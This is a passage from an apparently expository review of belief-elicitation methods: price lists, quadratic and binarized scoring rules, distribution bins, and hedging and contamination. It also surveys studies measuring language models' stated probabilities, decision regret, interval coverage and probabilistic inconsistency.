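With the full list, the truthful subject wins 65% of the time and has no reason to answer untruthfully. Echenique and Prasad also describe a faster solution for risk lists. It halves the remaining range with each question and changes the payment to depend only on the final decision.

### A scoring rule taken apart

Price lists and scoring rules are closely related. In the row where the lottery pays with chance τ, a subject who took the lottery loses 1 − τ in winning chance if the urn is Red, because the bet would have paid for certain. A subject who took the bet loses τ in winning chance if the urn is Blue. The loss in this row, written ℓ_τ, is zero when the subject chose the option that turned out better.

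Now let y be 1 if the urn is Red and 0 if it is Blue, and suppose the subject takes the bet whenever the report p is at least τ. Adding up the losses over every possible τ gives

(p − y)² = 2 ∫₀¹ ℓ_τ dτ.

A subject who reports 80% takes the lottery only in rows where τ is above 0.8. If the urn is Red, the losses come from those rows and fall from 0.2 to zero as τ rises, forming a triangle with an area of 0.02. Doubling that area gives 0.04, the squared error. If the urn is Blue, the losses come from the rows below 0.8 and form a triangle with an area of 0.32, which doubles to 0.64, also the squared error.

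The quadratic score therefore adds up the results of a price list with infinitely many rows. This also explains why small errors lower the expected score so little. A subject who believes 80% but reports 70% makes the wrong choice only in the rows between those numbers, where the bet and the lottery are almost equally good.

Other proper scoring rules give some rows more weight than others. The logarithmic rule weights each row by 1 / [τ(1 − τ)], which is largest near 0 and 1, so it penalizes confident errors heavily. An experimenter can get a similar effect by making some rows more likely to count. Healy considers giving more weight to rows near the expected switch point, where subjects have the least reason to choose carefully, but warns that this is harder to explain.

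### Nine decisions from a language model

In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (September 2026), Sun, Wang, Hartline and Hullman used this relationship to compare models' stated beliefs with their decisions. They gave each model a table of past cases, each with up to five yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no outcome, and then asked it to judge a new case.

The chance of a positive outcome depended only on how many features were present. With five features, the table had 300 cases, 50 for each number of features from zero to five. If the true chance for the new case was 80%, exactly 40 of the 50 cases with the same number of features had a positive outcome. The researchers used 49 true chances, from 2% to 98%, and shuffled each table into five different orders.

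One prompt explained the quadratic rule and asked for a probability. Nine separate prompts asked the model whether to label the new case positive. The penalty was 10τ for a false positive and 10(1 − τ) for a false negative, with τ running from 0.1 to 0.9, so the best decision was to label the case positive when its probability of being positive was above τ. These nine decisions work like the rows of a price list, although the model chose between labels instead of lotteries.

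Sun and colleagues measured the quality of a decision by its *regret*, the expected cost it adds compared with the best decision. They split total regret into two parts:

- *Belief loss* is the regret the model would have if it acted on its stated probability.
- The *optimization residual* is the total regret minus the belief loss.

Suppose the true chance is 80% and τ is 0.7, so the penalty is 7 for a false positive and 3 for a false negative. The expected penalty is 0.2 × 7 = 1.4 for a positive label and 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 for a negative label, so a negative label has a total regret of 1.0. If the model gives a probability of 60% and labels the case negative, all of the regret is belief loss, because a negative label is right at 60%. If it gives 80% and still labels the case negative, the belief loss is zero and the residual is 1.0.

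The residual can also be negative. If the model states 60% but labels the case positive, it makes the best decision despite stating the wrong probability. Belief loss is 1.0 and the residual is −1.0. A nonzero residual can therefore mean that the model failed to work out the best decision, or that it used a different probability from the one it stated.

Several models in reasoning mode had zero regret at every threshold when there were no features or only one feature. The table shows results with five features. Regret is averaged over the nine thresholds and scaled so that 1 is the largest possible loss. The last column gives the share of nine-decision sequences in which the model never switched back.

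| Model and reasoning setting | Total regret | Belief loss | Residual | Consistent sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, medium | 0.021 | 0.017 | 0.005 | 1.000 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, high | 0.016 | 0.026 | −0.010 | 0.984 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 0.022 | 0.016 | 0.007 | 0.955 |
| GPT-5.5, none | 0.034 | 0.015 | 0.019 | 0.841 |
| Llama 4 Scout, on | 0.049 | 0.039 | 0.010 | 0.563 |
| Qwen 3.6, none | 0.093 | 0.031 | 0.061 | 0.445 |

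Reasoning hardly changed GPT-5.5's belief loss, but it cut the residual from 0.019 to 0.005. Without reasoning, the model stated probabilities about as well as it did with reasoning, but used them worse. Only 85% of its sequences were consistent even when there were no features to consider, so the complexity of the data doesn't explain the problem. With reasoning, GPT-5.5 always chose the right label when given the probability.

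Some of the belief loss may not be a mistake. The models weren't told that only the number of features mattered, so a model could reasonably look for past cases with exactly the same features. When the researchers used the frequency among those cases as the correct answer, average regret with five features fell by 25%. For GPT-5.5 with reasoning, it almost disappeared. But exact matching can leave little data. There are ten ways to have two of five features, so each combination appears in only about five of the 300 cases.

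Sun and colleagues also compared stated probabilities with the beliefs implied by the switch points. The two were close for the three models at the top of the table and less close for Llama and Qwen. The comparison covers only consistent sequences, so it leaves out more than half of Qwen's five-feature decisions and probably makes the model look better than it is.

### Better beliefs without better decisions

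The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, in four ways. They rewarded the first version for accurate probabilities, the second for good decisions, and the third for accurate probabilities on half of the examples and good decisions on the other half. The fourth version stated a probability and then made a decision in the same conversation. It received one reward for accuracy and another for a decision consistent with its stated probability.

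They tested the results on tables like those above, on hail forecasts and on clinical notes. The differences are clearest in the hail forecasts. Negative numbers in the table mean less regret than before training, and the margins of error are all below 0.02.

| Training reward | Belief loss | Residual, separate windows | Total regret, separate windows | Total regret, same conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
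| Probabilities | −0.125 | +0.101 | −0.024 | −0.111 |
| Decisions | −0.020 | −0.165 | −0.184 | −0.032 |
| Both, on separate examples | −0.136 | −0.023 | −0.159 | −0.123 |
| Probability, then matching decision | −0.136 | +0.128 | −0.008 | −0.122 |

Training on probabilities made the model's stated numbers much better. It also improved the model's decisions when the stated number was still in the context window, but barely improved decisions made in a separate window. Rewarding decisions that matched the number didn't solve this problem, because the model had practiced only with the number in context.

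Training on decisions, by contrast, sharply reduced regret in separate windows but improved the stated probabilities only a little. When the model had to state a probability before deciding, most of the reduction in regret disappeared, presumably because the model relied on the poor estimate it had just stated.

Sun and colleagues suggest that this model may have learned a shortcut instead of forming a belief. But a model can have low regret at all nine thresholds only if its decisions switch near the true probability. This model's beliefs would therefore look more accurate on a price list than in its answers to a direct question. The skill also carried over to clinical decisions with a third option, to defer, which the model had not practiced. That makes a narrow shortcut less likely, though it doesn't show that the model has a probability it could report.

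The general pattern also appeared in Llama 3.1 8B, but one result was worse. After training on probabilities, regret from its hail decisions in the same conversation rose by 0.042, even though its belief loss fell.

### What a single switch shows about a model

If a model answers all ten rows in one context window, a single switch is weak evidence of a belief. Its earlier answers are in the context, and after "bet, bet, bet, lottery" the most likely continuation is "lottery". The model may also have learned from examples of price lists that respondents are supposed to switch only once. In either case, using the list is much like asking the model for a number directly, and the orderly answers are an example of Healy's false consistency.

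When each question is in a separate window, the model can't copy the pattern. Nine random answers would form a consistent sequence only 2% of the time, so even Qwen's 44.5% shows that the evidence influenced its decisions. GPT-5.5's perfect score with reasoning means that something stable guided its answers across hundreds of sets of nine separate prompts. This may have been a frequency it calculated afresh each time from the tables. It couldn't calculate a probability that way for an election, so it might be less consistent there.

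Consistent answers can still switch in the wrong place. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 made the decision implied by its stated probability in 87% of cases. If the other 13% had been independent slips, fewer than 40% of its sequences would have been consistent, but 82% to 90% were, depending on the number of features, so most of the disagreement must have come from shifted switch points. A model that labels every case positive would also have a perfect consistency score, so a researcher should include rows where the answer is obvious.

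With a model, a researcher can test how the list affects the answers by presenting the urn list in one window, the same list in reverse order in another, and each row alone in its own window. Comparing the switch points would show whether the model was following the order of the rows. A list running only from 50% to 100% would provide another check. If the switch point moved from 60% on the full list to 75% on the shorter one, the model would be choosing a row by its position in the list.

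## Eliciting whole distributions with bins and balls

The procedures described so far measure the probability of one event at a time. For a quantity such as next year's inflation, a single number can leave out most of what a forecaster believes. Suppose Ana and Ben both predict 3%. Ana thinks inflation is equally likely to be anywhere between 2% and 4%. Ben thinks it could be anywhere from 0% to 6%, with a 9% chance of more than 5%. A bank that lends at fixed rates would lose money if inflation rose above 5%, so it needs to know how likely that is as well as the 3% prediction.

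A *distribution* assigns a probability to every range of outcomes. In surveys, professional forecasters give a percentage chance for each of several listed ranges, called *bins*. Charles Manski argued in a 2004 review of survey research for asking ordinary households for probabilities too. In 2008, Delavande and Rohwedder gave survey respondents 20 balls to place in bins, so that every complete answer added up to 100%. Researchers can also ask for *quantiles* without using bins, such as the median or, for inflation, the rate it has a 90% chance of staying below.

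### An allocation of 20 balls

Each ball is worth 5%, so Ben has to round.

| Inflation | Ben's belief | Balls | Ben's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1% | 8% | 2 | 10% |
| 1 to 2% | 16% | 3 | 15% |
| 2 to 3% | 27% | 5 | 25% |
| 3 to 4% | 26% | 5 | 25% |
| 4 to 5% | 14% | 3 | 15% |
| 5 to 6% | 9% | 2 | 10% |

To summarize answers like these, *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (2026) uses the midpoint of each bin to calculate the mean. Ben's mean is

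(2 × 0.5 + 3 × 1.5 + 5 × 2.5 + 5 × 3.5 + 3 × 4.5 + 2 × 5.5) / 20 = 3.0%.

The average squared distance of the midpoints from this mean is 2.05. Outcomes also vary within a bin, which adds 1/12 if all values in a one-point bin are equally likely. The standard deviation is the square root of the total, or 1.46 points. Ana would put ten balls in each of the two middle bins, which gives the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.58 points.

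Rounding changed Ben's mean by only 0.01 points, but it raised the standard deviation from 1.40 to 1.46 because both outer bins gained probability. Rounding matters more for rare events, because someone who thinks a bin has a 2% chance must either leave it empty or give it 5%. Many surveys also leave the top bin open, so the researcher must choose its midpoint. Using 7% instead of 5.5% for Ben's top bin would raise the mean to 3.15%.

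### Paying for a distribution

Harrison and colleagues, among others, have applied the quadratic scoring rule to bins. Write rᵢ for the probability reported for bin i. If inflation falls in bin k, the forecaster receives

S = 1 − ½ × [(1 − rₖ)² + the sum of rᵢ² over all other bins].

With two bins, this rule is the same as the rule for a single event. A false report lowers the expected payment by half the sum, over all bins, of the squared differences between reported and believed probabilities.

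Suppose Ben's beliefs match the balls exactly, but he reports Ana's distribution. His expected loss is 0.095, or 95 cents if one unit is worth $10. If the survey divides every bin into ten narrower ones, each difference between the two distributions becomes a tenth as large and its square a hundredth as large, while the number of bins rises tenfold. The expected loss from the same false report therefore falls to less than ten cents. De Haan (2020), in *Eliciting belief distributions using a random two-level partitioning of the state space*, proves that the rule's incentive to report truthfully shrinks towards zero as the bins become finer.

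De Haan's alternative pays a fixed prize:

1. The forecaster reports a distribution.
2. The computer randomly divides the bins into groups and each group into subgroups.
3. Actual inflation falls in one of the groups. The forecaster wins if it also falls in the subgroup that the report made likeliest within that group.

For example, one group might be 3 to 6%, divided into 3 to 5% and 5 to 6%. Ben's report puts 40% on the lower part and 10% on the upper part, so he bets on the lower part and wins if inflation is 3.6%. Because the draw doesn't depend on the report, a forecaster who reports truthfully always bets on the subgroup they think is most likely.

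With only a few bins, many false reports lead to the same bets as the truth. De Haan gives an example in which a forecaster believes three outcomes have chances of 45%, 30% and 25%. A truthful report wins 67.2% of the time. De Haan says a false report of 56%, 20% and 24% wins 61% of the time, but the probabilities in the example imply 65.4%. The false report therefore lowers the chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, slightly less than the two-point drop when the computer divides the outcomes only once. So the example doesn't show that subgroups strengthen the incentive overall, although they can expose errors about the less likely outcomes. In de Haan's simulations with many bins, the method kept its incentives while the quadratic rule and the lottery mechanism lost theirs. The simulations don't show whether people would understand the method.

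Quantiles need a different payment rule. For the 90% quantile, an experimenter can deduct nine cents for each unit by which inflation exceeds the report and one cent for each unit by which it falls short. Raising the report slightly saves nine cents per unit times the chance that inflation is higher, and costs one cent per unit times the chance that it is lower. The two balance when the chance of higher inflation is 10%, so a risk-neutral forecaster does best by reporting their true 90% quantile.

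### How people fill in the bins

The format affects how accurately people report a distribution. Goldstein and Rothschild (2014), in *Lay understanding of probability distributions*, found that a graphical method gave more accurate answers than the standard one on ten measures, even after the standard answers were cleaned up. Crosetto and de Haan (2023), in *Comparing input interfaces to elicit belief distributions*, compared a text form, sliders, a tool like one on a popular forecasting website, and a click-and-drag chart. The chart produced the least bias and the closest match to a fixed target. This shows that people can enter a given distribution accurately, but not that they report their own beliefs truthfully.

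Leemann, Stoetzer and Traunmüller (2021) tested five methods in online surveys and found that one proposed by Manski reliably measured citizens' average beliefs. But the choice of method can change the result, as Hu and Simmons report in *Different Methods Elicit Different Belief Distributions*, which covers ten studies.

The choice of bins can also change the answer. Fox and Clemen argued in 2005 that people start by giving every bin the same probability and then adjust too little. Suppose someone with no idea about inflation sees the bins "below 2%", "2 to 3%", "3 to 4%" and "above 4%". Spreading the balls evenly gives a 50% chance of inflation above 3%. If the bins are "below 1%", "1 to 2%", "2 to 3%" and "above 3%", an even spread gives 25%.

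### Repeated guesses from a language model

A researcher can ask a language model for bin percentages or quantiles, as with a person. The researcher can also ask for a single forecast hundreds of times, in separate context windows, and treat the spread of answers as the model's distribution. But this spread measures how much the model's answers vary, which can differ from the uncertainty expressed in its bin percentages or quantiles. A model that always gives the middle of its distribution would answer "3%" every time, whether its beliefs were like Ana's or Ben's.

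Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to answer A with a 70% chance and B with a 30% chance. It answered A in all 200 runs. Across five such tasks, the sampled answers put an average of 52% of the probability in the wrong place. When the model described the distribution instead, the figure was 3%, but the prompt had stated the distribution, so the model could repeat it.

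A test with opinion surveys avoids this problem. GPT-4o answered 100 questions while playing 100 people with different backgrounds, and the researchers compared its pooled answers with a real survey. These answers misplaced 46% of the probability, while the model's direct estimates of the distribution of public opinion misplaced 22%. In a separate check that repeated each combination of person and question 50 times, the model gave the same answer every time for 57% of the combinations.

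Training models to follow instructions seems to make their answers less varied. For Qwen2.5-7B, sampling misplaced 20% of the probability before this training and 54% after it. *Failure to Mix* (2025) also found that models told to give an answer with a set probability almost always gave the more likely one. In *BehaviorBench* (2026), most general-purpose models described human answers more accurately than they simulated them, but Centaur-70B, a model built to imitate human behavior, ranked second at simulating and last at describing. *Sample What You Say* (2026) develops a way to train models to sample from the distributions they state, which could narrow the gap.

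Researchers can estimate the spread of a model's numerical answers without generating samples. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) predicts it from the model's internal activity. Its 95% intervals contained about 95% of the numbers the model would have written, but they would not necessarily contain the true value 95% of the time.

### How often the intervals contain the truth

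Asking for quantiles lets researchers check the width of a model's distribution. The 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles form a 95% interval, which should contain the true value in 95% of cases. *Coverage* is the proportion of intervals that do contain it. Little evidence exists on models' inflation distributions, but studies of other quantities find that models' intervals are much too narrow.

In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models from 2025 for 400 population statistics, such as smoking rates and average salaries. The models' 95% intervals contained the truth only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. More reasoning widened the intervals without improving coverage. If errors followed a normal distribution centered on zero, the intervals would have to be 3.4 times as wide in the best case and 17 times as wide in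 the worst to reach 95% coverage.

The intervals' centers were a problem as well as their widths. On questions from a US health survey, the models' median estimate was 18.0%, while the median true value was 40.3%. An interval centered that far from the truth can miss it even if its width is otherwise reasonable.

*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) found that models' 99% intervals for rough numerical estimates contained the truth 65% of the time on average. The paper suggests that models behave as if they ignored the tails of their distributions. Ignoring the tails would explain intervals that are too narrow, but not estimates that are consistently too low.

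Both studies corrected the intervals with *conformal prediction*, which uses past errors to set a new width. Hobor and colleagues divided each error on a set of practice questions by the width of the model's interval. Suppose this ratio was at most 3 in 95% of cases. If the model gives an estimate of 12% and an interval from 10% to 14%, the width is 4 points, so the corrected interval is 12% ± 12 points. The correction brought coverage close to 95% in most cases. It makes the interval more useful, but it doesn't show that the original interval misreported the model's belief, since the model may have been overconfident.

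### Priors for statistical analysis

Statisticians can use distributions elicited from models as *priors* in Bayesian analyses. A prior is the distribution an analyst assigns to an unknown quantity before seeing the data. Experts can supply priors, but interviewing them takes time.

The width of the prior determines how much the data can change the result. If the prior and the data each give an estimate with a standard deviation of 1, the analysis weights them equally. If the prior's standard deviation should have been 2, its weight should have been only 20%. A prior from an overconfident model can therefore outweigh good evidence when the sample is small, which is when analysts most want a prior.

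*Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics* (2025) asked models to suggest priors and then reflect on their choices. Moderately informative priors were often too confident and agreed poorly with the data. Claude and Gemini gave better priors than ChatGPT. The models tended to make some priors too wide and others too narrow, so widening them all by the same factor wouldn't solve the problem.

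*When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) describes newer methods, including one that combines priors from many rewordings of a prompt and another that has the model generate artificial data. Combining priors across rewordings can show how much they depend on wording, but it can't correct an error they all share. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* also compares the models' priors with simple ones centered on zero and checks whether the models had memorized the datasets. Without the memorization check, a model that had already seen the results could appear to be good at predicting them.

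### Five weighted estimates

Some researchers ask for several estimates of one probability, with a weight for each. In an example from *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026), GPT-6.1 Sol read about a keen birdwatcher and judged the chance that he was a truck driver who belonged to a birdwatching club. Asked directly, it answered 2%. In a separate window, it gave estimates of 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with weights of 0.15, 0.30, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10. Their weighted average is 1.925%.

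These weights form a distribution over probabilities, unlike Ben's distribution over inflation rates. For a single bet on the statement, only the average matters. Five estimates in one answer also aren't independent, because the model generates each one with the earlier ones in its context.

Jhang tested whether this format improves accuracy in four models without reasoning mode. Some problems required Bayes' rule. Others required an average across two groups, with the same facts given as either success rates or failure rates. The table shows the average error in percentage points.

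| Request | Bayes' rule | Average across groups |
|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 5.05 | 7.89 |
| Calculation steps, then one estimate | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| Five estimates | 7.75 | 0.08 |
| Five estimates with weights | 10.51 | 2.13 |

Requesting weights made the answers less accurate. When Jhang ignored the weights and took a simple average of the same five estimates, the error on the Bayes problems changed by only 0.05 points, so the request itself must have led the models to write worse estimates. On the other problems, five weighted estimates were better than one, but most of this improvement came from a single model, Gemma 4.

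More capable models were less affected. In an earlier part of the study, which used problems these models solved almost perfectly, asking for weighted estimates raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's error by about one point and slightly lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's.

Another of Jhang's experiments is closer to asking for bin percentages. The same four models estimated the chances of three outcomes, exactly one of which had to happen. The average error was 8.67 points when the prompt required the chances to add up to 100%. It fell to 7.40 when Jhang dropped this requirement and rescaled the answers afterwards. Asking about each outcome in a separate window gave an error of 6.96, which was not reliably better than rescaling three estimates given together. A researcher could therefore let the model fill in the bins without requiring a total of 100% and rescale the results, though the experiment didn't test ordered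 bins.

### Moving the bins

If a model's bin percentages reflect a stable distribution, the probability it gives two merged bins should equal the sum of their separate probabilities. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested this with 15 models and 100 forecasts of a stock's next-day return. They divided the possible returns into four bins and asked about each bin and every combination of two or three, with each of the 14 questions in a separate context window.

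In one case, a model gave two neighboring bins probabilities of 40.00% and 38.33%, but gave the merged bin 81.67% instead of their sum, 78.33%. Someone betting at these odds could make a certain profit by buying the two bins separately and selling the merged one. Andrews and Sarkar measured inconsistency by the largest certain profit per dollar staked that a bettor could make from all 14 answers. This also equals the smallest amount that would make all the answers consistent if each could be raised or lowered by up to that amount.

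The average was 0.2 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and 20 points for Mistral Small 3.2, so moving the bins would barely change the first model's distribution but could greatly change the second's. The models' accuracy differed much less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216. Telling GPT-OSS-120B how many past returns had fallen in each bin made it more consistent, but instructing it to count them and adjust the result made it less consistent.

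*Beyond Calibration* (2026) found larger inconsistencies when it asked separately about three labels, exactly one of which applied. The three probabilities should have totaled 100%, but they averaged a total of 114% for a decision model called Jev and 71% for Qwen3.8-27B. When two labels were merged into one, both models gave the merged label less probability than the two separate labels combined, by 14 points for Jev and 4 for Qwen. Psychologists have found a similar effect in people, who judge an event more likely when its description lists the ways it could happen.

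Training can make the problem worse or better. *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A* (2026) regrouped the answer options given to models that make decisions about images. For the smallest model's most confident answers, ordinary training raised inconsistency from 9.3 to 13.4 points, while training on regrouped questions lowered it to 3.4.

The number of balls could also matter. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that models stated their confidence best on a scale from 0 to 20, which has the same steps as 20 balls. But when Jhang replaced a scale of 0 to 100 with one of 0 to 13 or 0 to 15, errors on probability problems rose by 7 to 12 points. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because dividing a percentage by five is easier than converting it to thirteenths.

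A researcher could test the inflation bins by showing a model the two lists from the human example in separate windows and comparing the probabilities it gives for inflation above 3%. A model that spread its probability evenly across the bins would answer 50% for the first list and 25% for the second. A smaller change might be reasonable, because survey designers usually choose bins around likely outcomes, so the list carries information. The researcher should therefore tell the model that the bins were chosen at random. As a check on both lists, a third window could ask for the median and other quantiles without showing any bins.

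## Hedging and contamination between questions

Subjects who are asked for a belief usually also play a game or make a choice, and the two tasks can interfere with each other. Subjects may *hedge* by shading their reported belief so that it pays well when the other task pays badly. Asking for a belief can also change later answers or choices, which is called *contamination*.

### A stake in the event

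Suppose the subject in the urn experiment already holds a ticket that pays $10 if the urn is Red. The experimenter asks for the probability of Red and pays by the quadratic rule, with one unit worth $10. The subject has square-root utility and believes that Red has an 80% chance.

A truthful report would earn $19.60 in total if the urn is Red, but only $3.60 if it is Blue. Reporting 68% changes these totals to $18.98 and $5.38, and no other report gives this person a higher expected utility. Without the ticket, they would report 74%.

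The table shows this person's best reports for three beliefs. The last column assumes a $10 prize under the binarized rule.

| Belief | Quadratic rule, no ticket | Quadratic rule, ticket | Binarized rule, ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 74% | 68% | 62% |
| 50% | 50% | 41% | 29% |
| 20% | 26% | 18% | 9% |

The ticket lowers every report, even those already below 50%, rather than pulling reports toward the center. Armantier and Treich prove that a stake of this kind lowers the reports of any risk-averse subject under any proper scoring rule. This doesn't always make the reports less accurate. At a belief of 20%, the ticket brings the report under the quadratic rule closer to that belief.

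The binarized rule does worse here, even though it removes the effect of risk aversion when there is no ticket. If the urn is Red, the subject already has $10 from the ticket and so values the prize less. A price list would give the same distorted numbers. In theory, the experimenter can solve the problem by paying for everything, including the ticket, in chances of winning a single prize.

### Side bets

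If subjects can choose how much to bet on the event, their reports may contain no information about their beliefs at all. Suppose each dollar bet on Red wins k dollars if the urn is Red and is lost if it is Blue. Write u′(Red) and u′(Blue) for the extra utility of a little more money in each case. The size of the bet is best when

p × k × u′(Red) = (1 − p) × u′(Blue),

and the report is best when

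p × (1 − r) × u′(Red) = (1 − p) × r × u′(Blue).

Dividing one equation by the other removes the belief p and leaves r = 1/(1 + k). If the bet pays even money, the best report is 50% whenever the subject bets some but not all of the available money. The belief then determines the size of the bet but not the report, which depends only on the odds.

Armantier and Treich tested these predictions on 301 current and former students in Burkina Faso, who could earn up to 4,000 CFA francs (about $9) for reporting the chances of various dice rolls. Some groups received a bonus of 2,000 or 8,000 francs if the event happened. Others received 2,000 francs that they could bet on the event, for a payout of two or four times the bet.

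The bonuses lowered the reported probabilities, and the larger bonus lowered them more, but reports of the smallest probabilities hardly changed. Subjects who could bet put a lot of money on likely events while reporting lower probabilities for them than the control group did. They seem to have used the scoring rule as insurance. However, their reports still rose with the true probability, although under the formula many of them should have been the same.

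### When people notice the opportunity

Those subjects could earn far more than is usual in a laboratory. *Belief elicitation in experiments* (Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues, 2010) tested for hedging with ordinary payments. In the first experiment, 60 students in London played a game in which one player could trust another to cooperate. They also guessed how many of the nine others in their session would cooperate. A student could hedge by trusting the other player while making a pessimistic guess.

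Half of the students earned money from both tasks. The other half earned money from only one, picked at random, which should remove the reason to hedge. The two groups behaved almost identically. Sixteen of 30 students trusted the other player when both tasks paid, and 17 of 30 did when only one paid. Those who trusted guessed an average of 6.13 cooperators when both tasks paid and 6.18 when only one did.

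Blanco and colleagues then made the opportunity to hedge as obvious as they could. In Copenhagen, pairs of students each chose X or Y and were paid for this task only if their choices differed. Each student also earned money for correctly guessing the other's choice. A student who chose X and guessed X was therefore sure to be paid for exactly one task. If each task paid $10, that student would earn $10 for certain, while a student who chose X and guessed Y would earn $20 or nothing. A person with square-root utility would hedge unless they were at least 71% sure of the other student's choice.

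When both tasks paid, 13 of 40 students chose a hedging combination and stated full confidence in the guess. When only one task paid, 12 of 74 did. This difference is borderline statistically significant. The difference in the students' written explanations is clearer, as 15 of the 40 described the hedging opportunity, compared with 2 of the 74.

Some students who noticed the opportunity to hedge didn't use it. They chose Y because they expected others to choose X and guess X. Hedging can therefore change the choices and beliefs of people who don't hedge. When students were offered a guess that paid the same whatever happened, hedging nearly disappeared, but many of them took that guess, which reveals little about their beliefs.

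### Paying for one task at random

Paying for one randomly chosen task removes the incentive to hedge, because money from one task can no longer make up for a loss in the other. Suppose a student believes that the other player will choose Y with probability p, and a coin flip decides whether the student is paid for their own choice or for their guess. If the student chooses X, which wins when the other player chooses Y, and also guesses Y, they win with probability p. If they hedge, so that one task wins when the other player chooses Y and the other task wins otherwise, they win with probability ½p + ½(1 − p), or 50%. Hedging therefore lowers the chance of winning if p is above 50%.

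An explainer from Ohio State University illustrates the more general problem with shoes. People who would rather have a piece of fruit than a single shoe may still choose a left shoe in one task and a right shoe in the next if they keep both. Choosing X and guessing X complement each other in the same way.

Healy, Azrieli and Chambers prove in *Incentives in Experiments* that if subjects satisfy a condition called *monotonicity*, paying for one randomly chosen task is essentially the only incentive-compatible scheme. Monotonicity means that if a subject starts with the answer they like best in each task considered alone, replacing any of those answers with a worse one makes the whole gamble less attractive. Paying for every task requires a different condition, which rules out cases like the shoes.

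Ambiguity aversion can break monotonicity. Four of the Copenhagen students who were paid for one task appeared to understand the procedure but still chose the hedging combination, explaining that they wanted to be right in one of the two tasks. That combination gave them a known 50% chance of winning, while the alternative depended on a stranger's choice. Brown and Healy's price-list experiment is another warning, since random payment changed people's choices when all the rows were on one screen.

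The order of the draws may matter too. *Randomize at your own Risk* compares selecting the paid task before the ambiguity is resolved with selecting it afterwards. If people reason about whatever is settled first, selecting the task first should make it harder for them to use the random draw as a hedge.

Experimenters can also keep the payment for beliefs small, though this gives subjects less reason to answer carefully. Another precaution is to have subjects play against one person and predict the choice of another. But as Blanco and colleagues point out, subjects can still hedge if they expect everyone to behave alike.

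### Questions that change behavior

None of these payment schemes prevents contamination. In 2000, Rachel Croson reported that people playing a prisoner's dilemma defected more often if they had stated what they expected the other player to do. Defecting earns more in this game whatever the other player does, so the question may have increased defection by leading people to study the payoffs. Wilcox and Feltovich couldn't replicate this result, according to *Belief Elicitation in Experiments* (2008), an earlier version of the paper by Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues.

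In a 2010 paper, Simon Gächter and Elke Renner studied games in which people contribute to a common fund. Asking participants for their beliefs without paying for accuracy made no significant difference to contributions, but paying for accuracy tended to raise them. In Croson's experiment, by contrast, asking for beliefs was associated with less cooperation.

Rutström and Wilcox used repeated matching pennies, in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. Asking players for their beliefs and paying them by a scoring rule changed how they played in the early rounds, but only among players whose payoffs differed greatly between the two options. Asking without paying had no such effect. Several other studies found no contamination, so an experimenter can't predict its size or direction and correct for it.

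Asking for the belief after the choice keeps the question from influencing that choice, but subjects may then report whatever belief justifies what they did. Offerman, Sonnemans and Schram tested for this in 1996 and found no significant difference between the beliefs of players and those of spectators who only made predictions.

### What separate context windows solve

With a language model, asking for the belief and the choice in separate context windows prevents contamination. If the model is partway through a long assignment, the researcher can copy the window, ask for the belief in one copy and let the model continue working in the other. Both copies have the same history up to that point, which is impossible with a person.

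Separate windows also prevent hedging against a payment mentioned only in the other window, but they don't remove a stake that comes from the assignment itself. A model that can't finish its work unless a certain file exists is in the same position as the ticket holder when the researcher asks how likely the file is to exist.

A stake in the outcome is less of a problem in training. Damani and colleagues' reward is a point for a correct answer minus a Brier penalty. Up to a constant, this is the same as holding the $10 ticket while being paid by the quadratic rule. A risk-averse person would report too low a number under this reward, but training raises the average reward, which is highest for a truthful report.

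Other text in the same window can also affect an answer, even when the window is new. Andrews and Sarkar added irrelevant notes to their questions about stock returns, such as that the person asking had drunk coffee that morning. Most of the notes made GPT-OSS-120B's answers less consistent with one another, in some cases by a factor of about ten. Two of the most harmful were an expression of optimism and an uninformed guess that "the probability is around 70%". If the guess pulled the model's answers towards 70% for both an event and its opposite, the two probabilities would add up to more than 100%.

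Finally, answers from separate windows may come from different chains of reasoning. A person who reports an 80% chance of Red and then bets on Blue at even odds has acted against their own report, but a model that does this in two windows may have worked out a different probability in each and acted on it both times. However, random variation explains little of the inconsistency Andrews and Sarkar found. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five repetitions for 95% of questions, and averaging the repetitions reduced the inconsistency only modestly. Most of it came from how the model responded to different questions about the same returns.

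### Asking together and apart

Andrews and Sarkar measure inconsistency as the largest profit per dollar staked that a bettor could guarantee by trading at the model's stated probabilities.

In their example, two neighboring bins have probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833, but the merged bin has a probability of 0.8167. A bettor who buys a third of a bet on each small bin and sells a third of a bet on the merged one makes a certain profit of (0.8167 − 0.4000 − 0.3833) / 3, or 1.1 cents. Raising each small bin's probability by 1.1 points and lowering the merged bin's by the same amount would make the three consistent.

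Unlike a scoring rule, this measure doesn't require anyone to observe the outcome. When Andrews and Sarkar applied it to returns two, five and ten years away, the guaranteed profit was 0.7 to 0.8 cents per dollar, compared with 0.2 cents for next-day returns. But it measures only consistency, not accuracy, and a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly consistent.

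When Andrews and Sarkar gave GPT-OSS-120B all 14 questions in one prompt instead of in separate windows, the guaranteed profit fell almost to zero, and rounding could explain what was left.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar difference with questions about future events, such as whether a film would score at least 95% on a review site. They tested three rules, with ten scenarios for each:

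- The probabilities of all the possible outcomes must add up to 100%.
- A broader event can't be less likely than a narrower one that it includes.
- Two descriptions of the same event must get the same probability.

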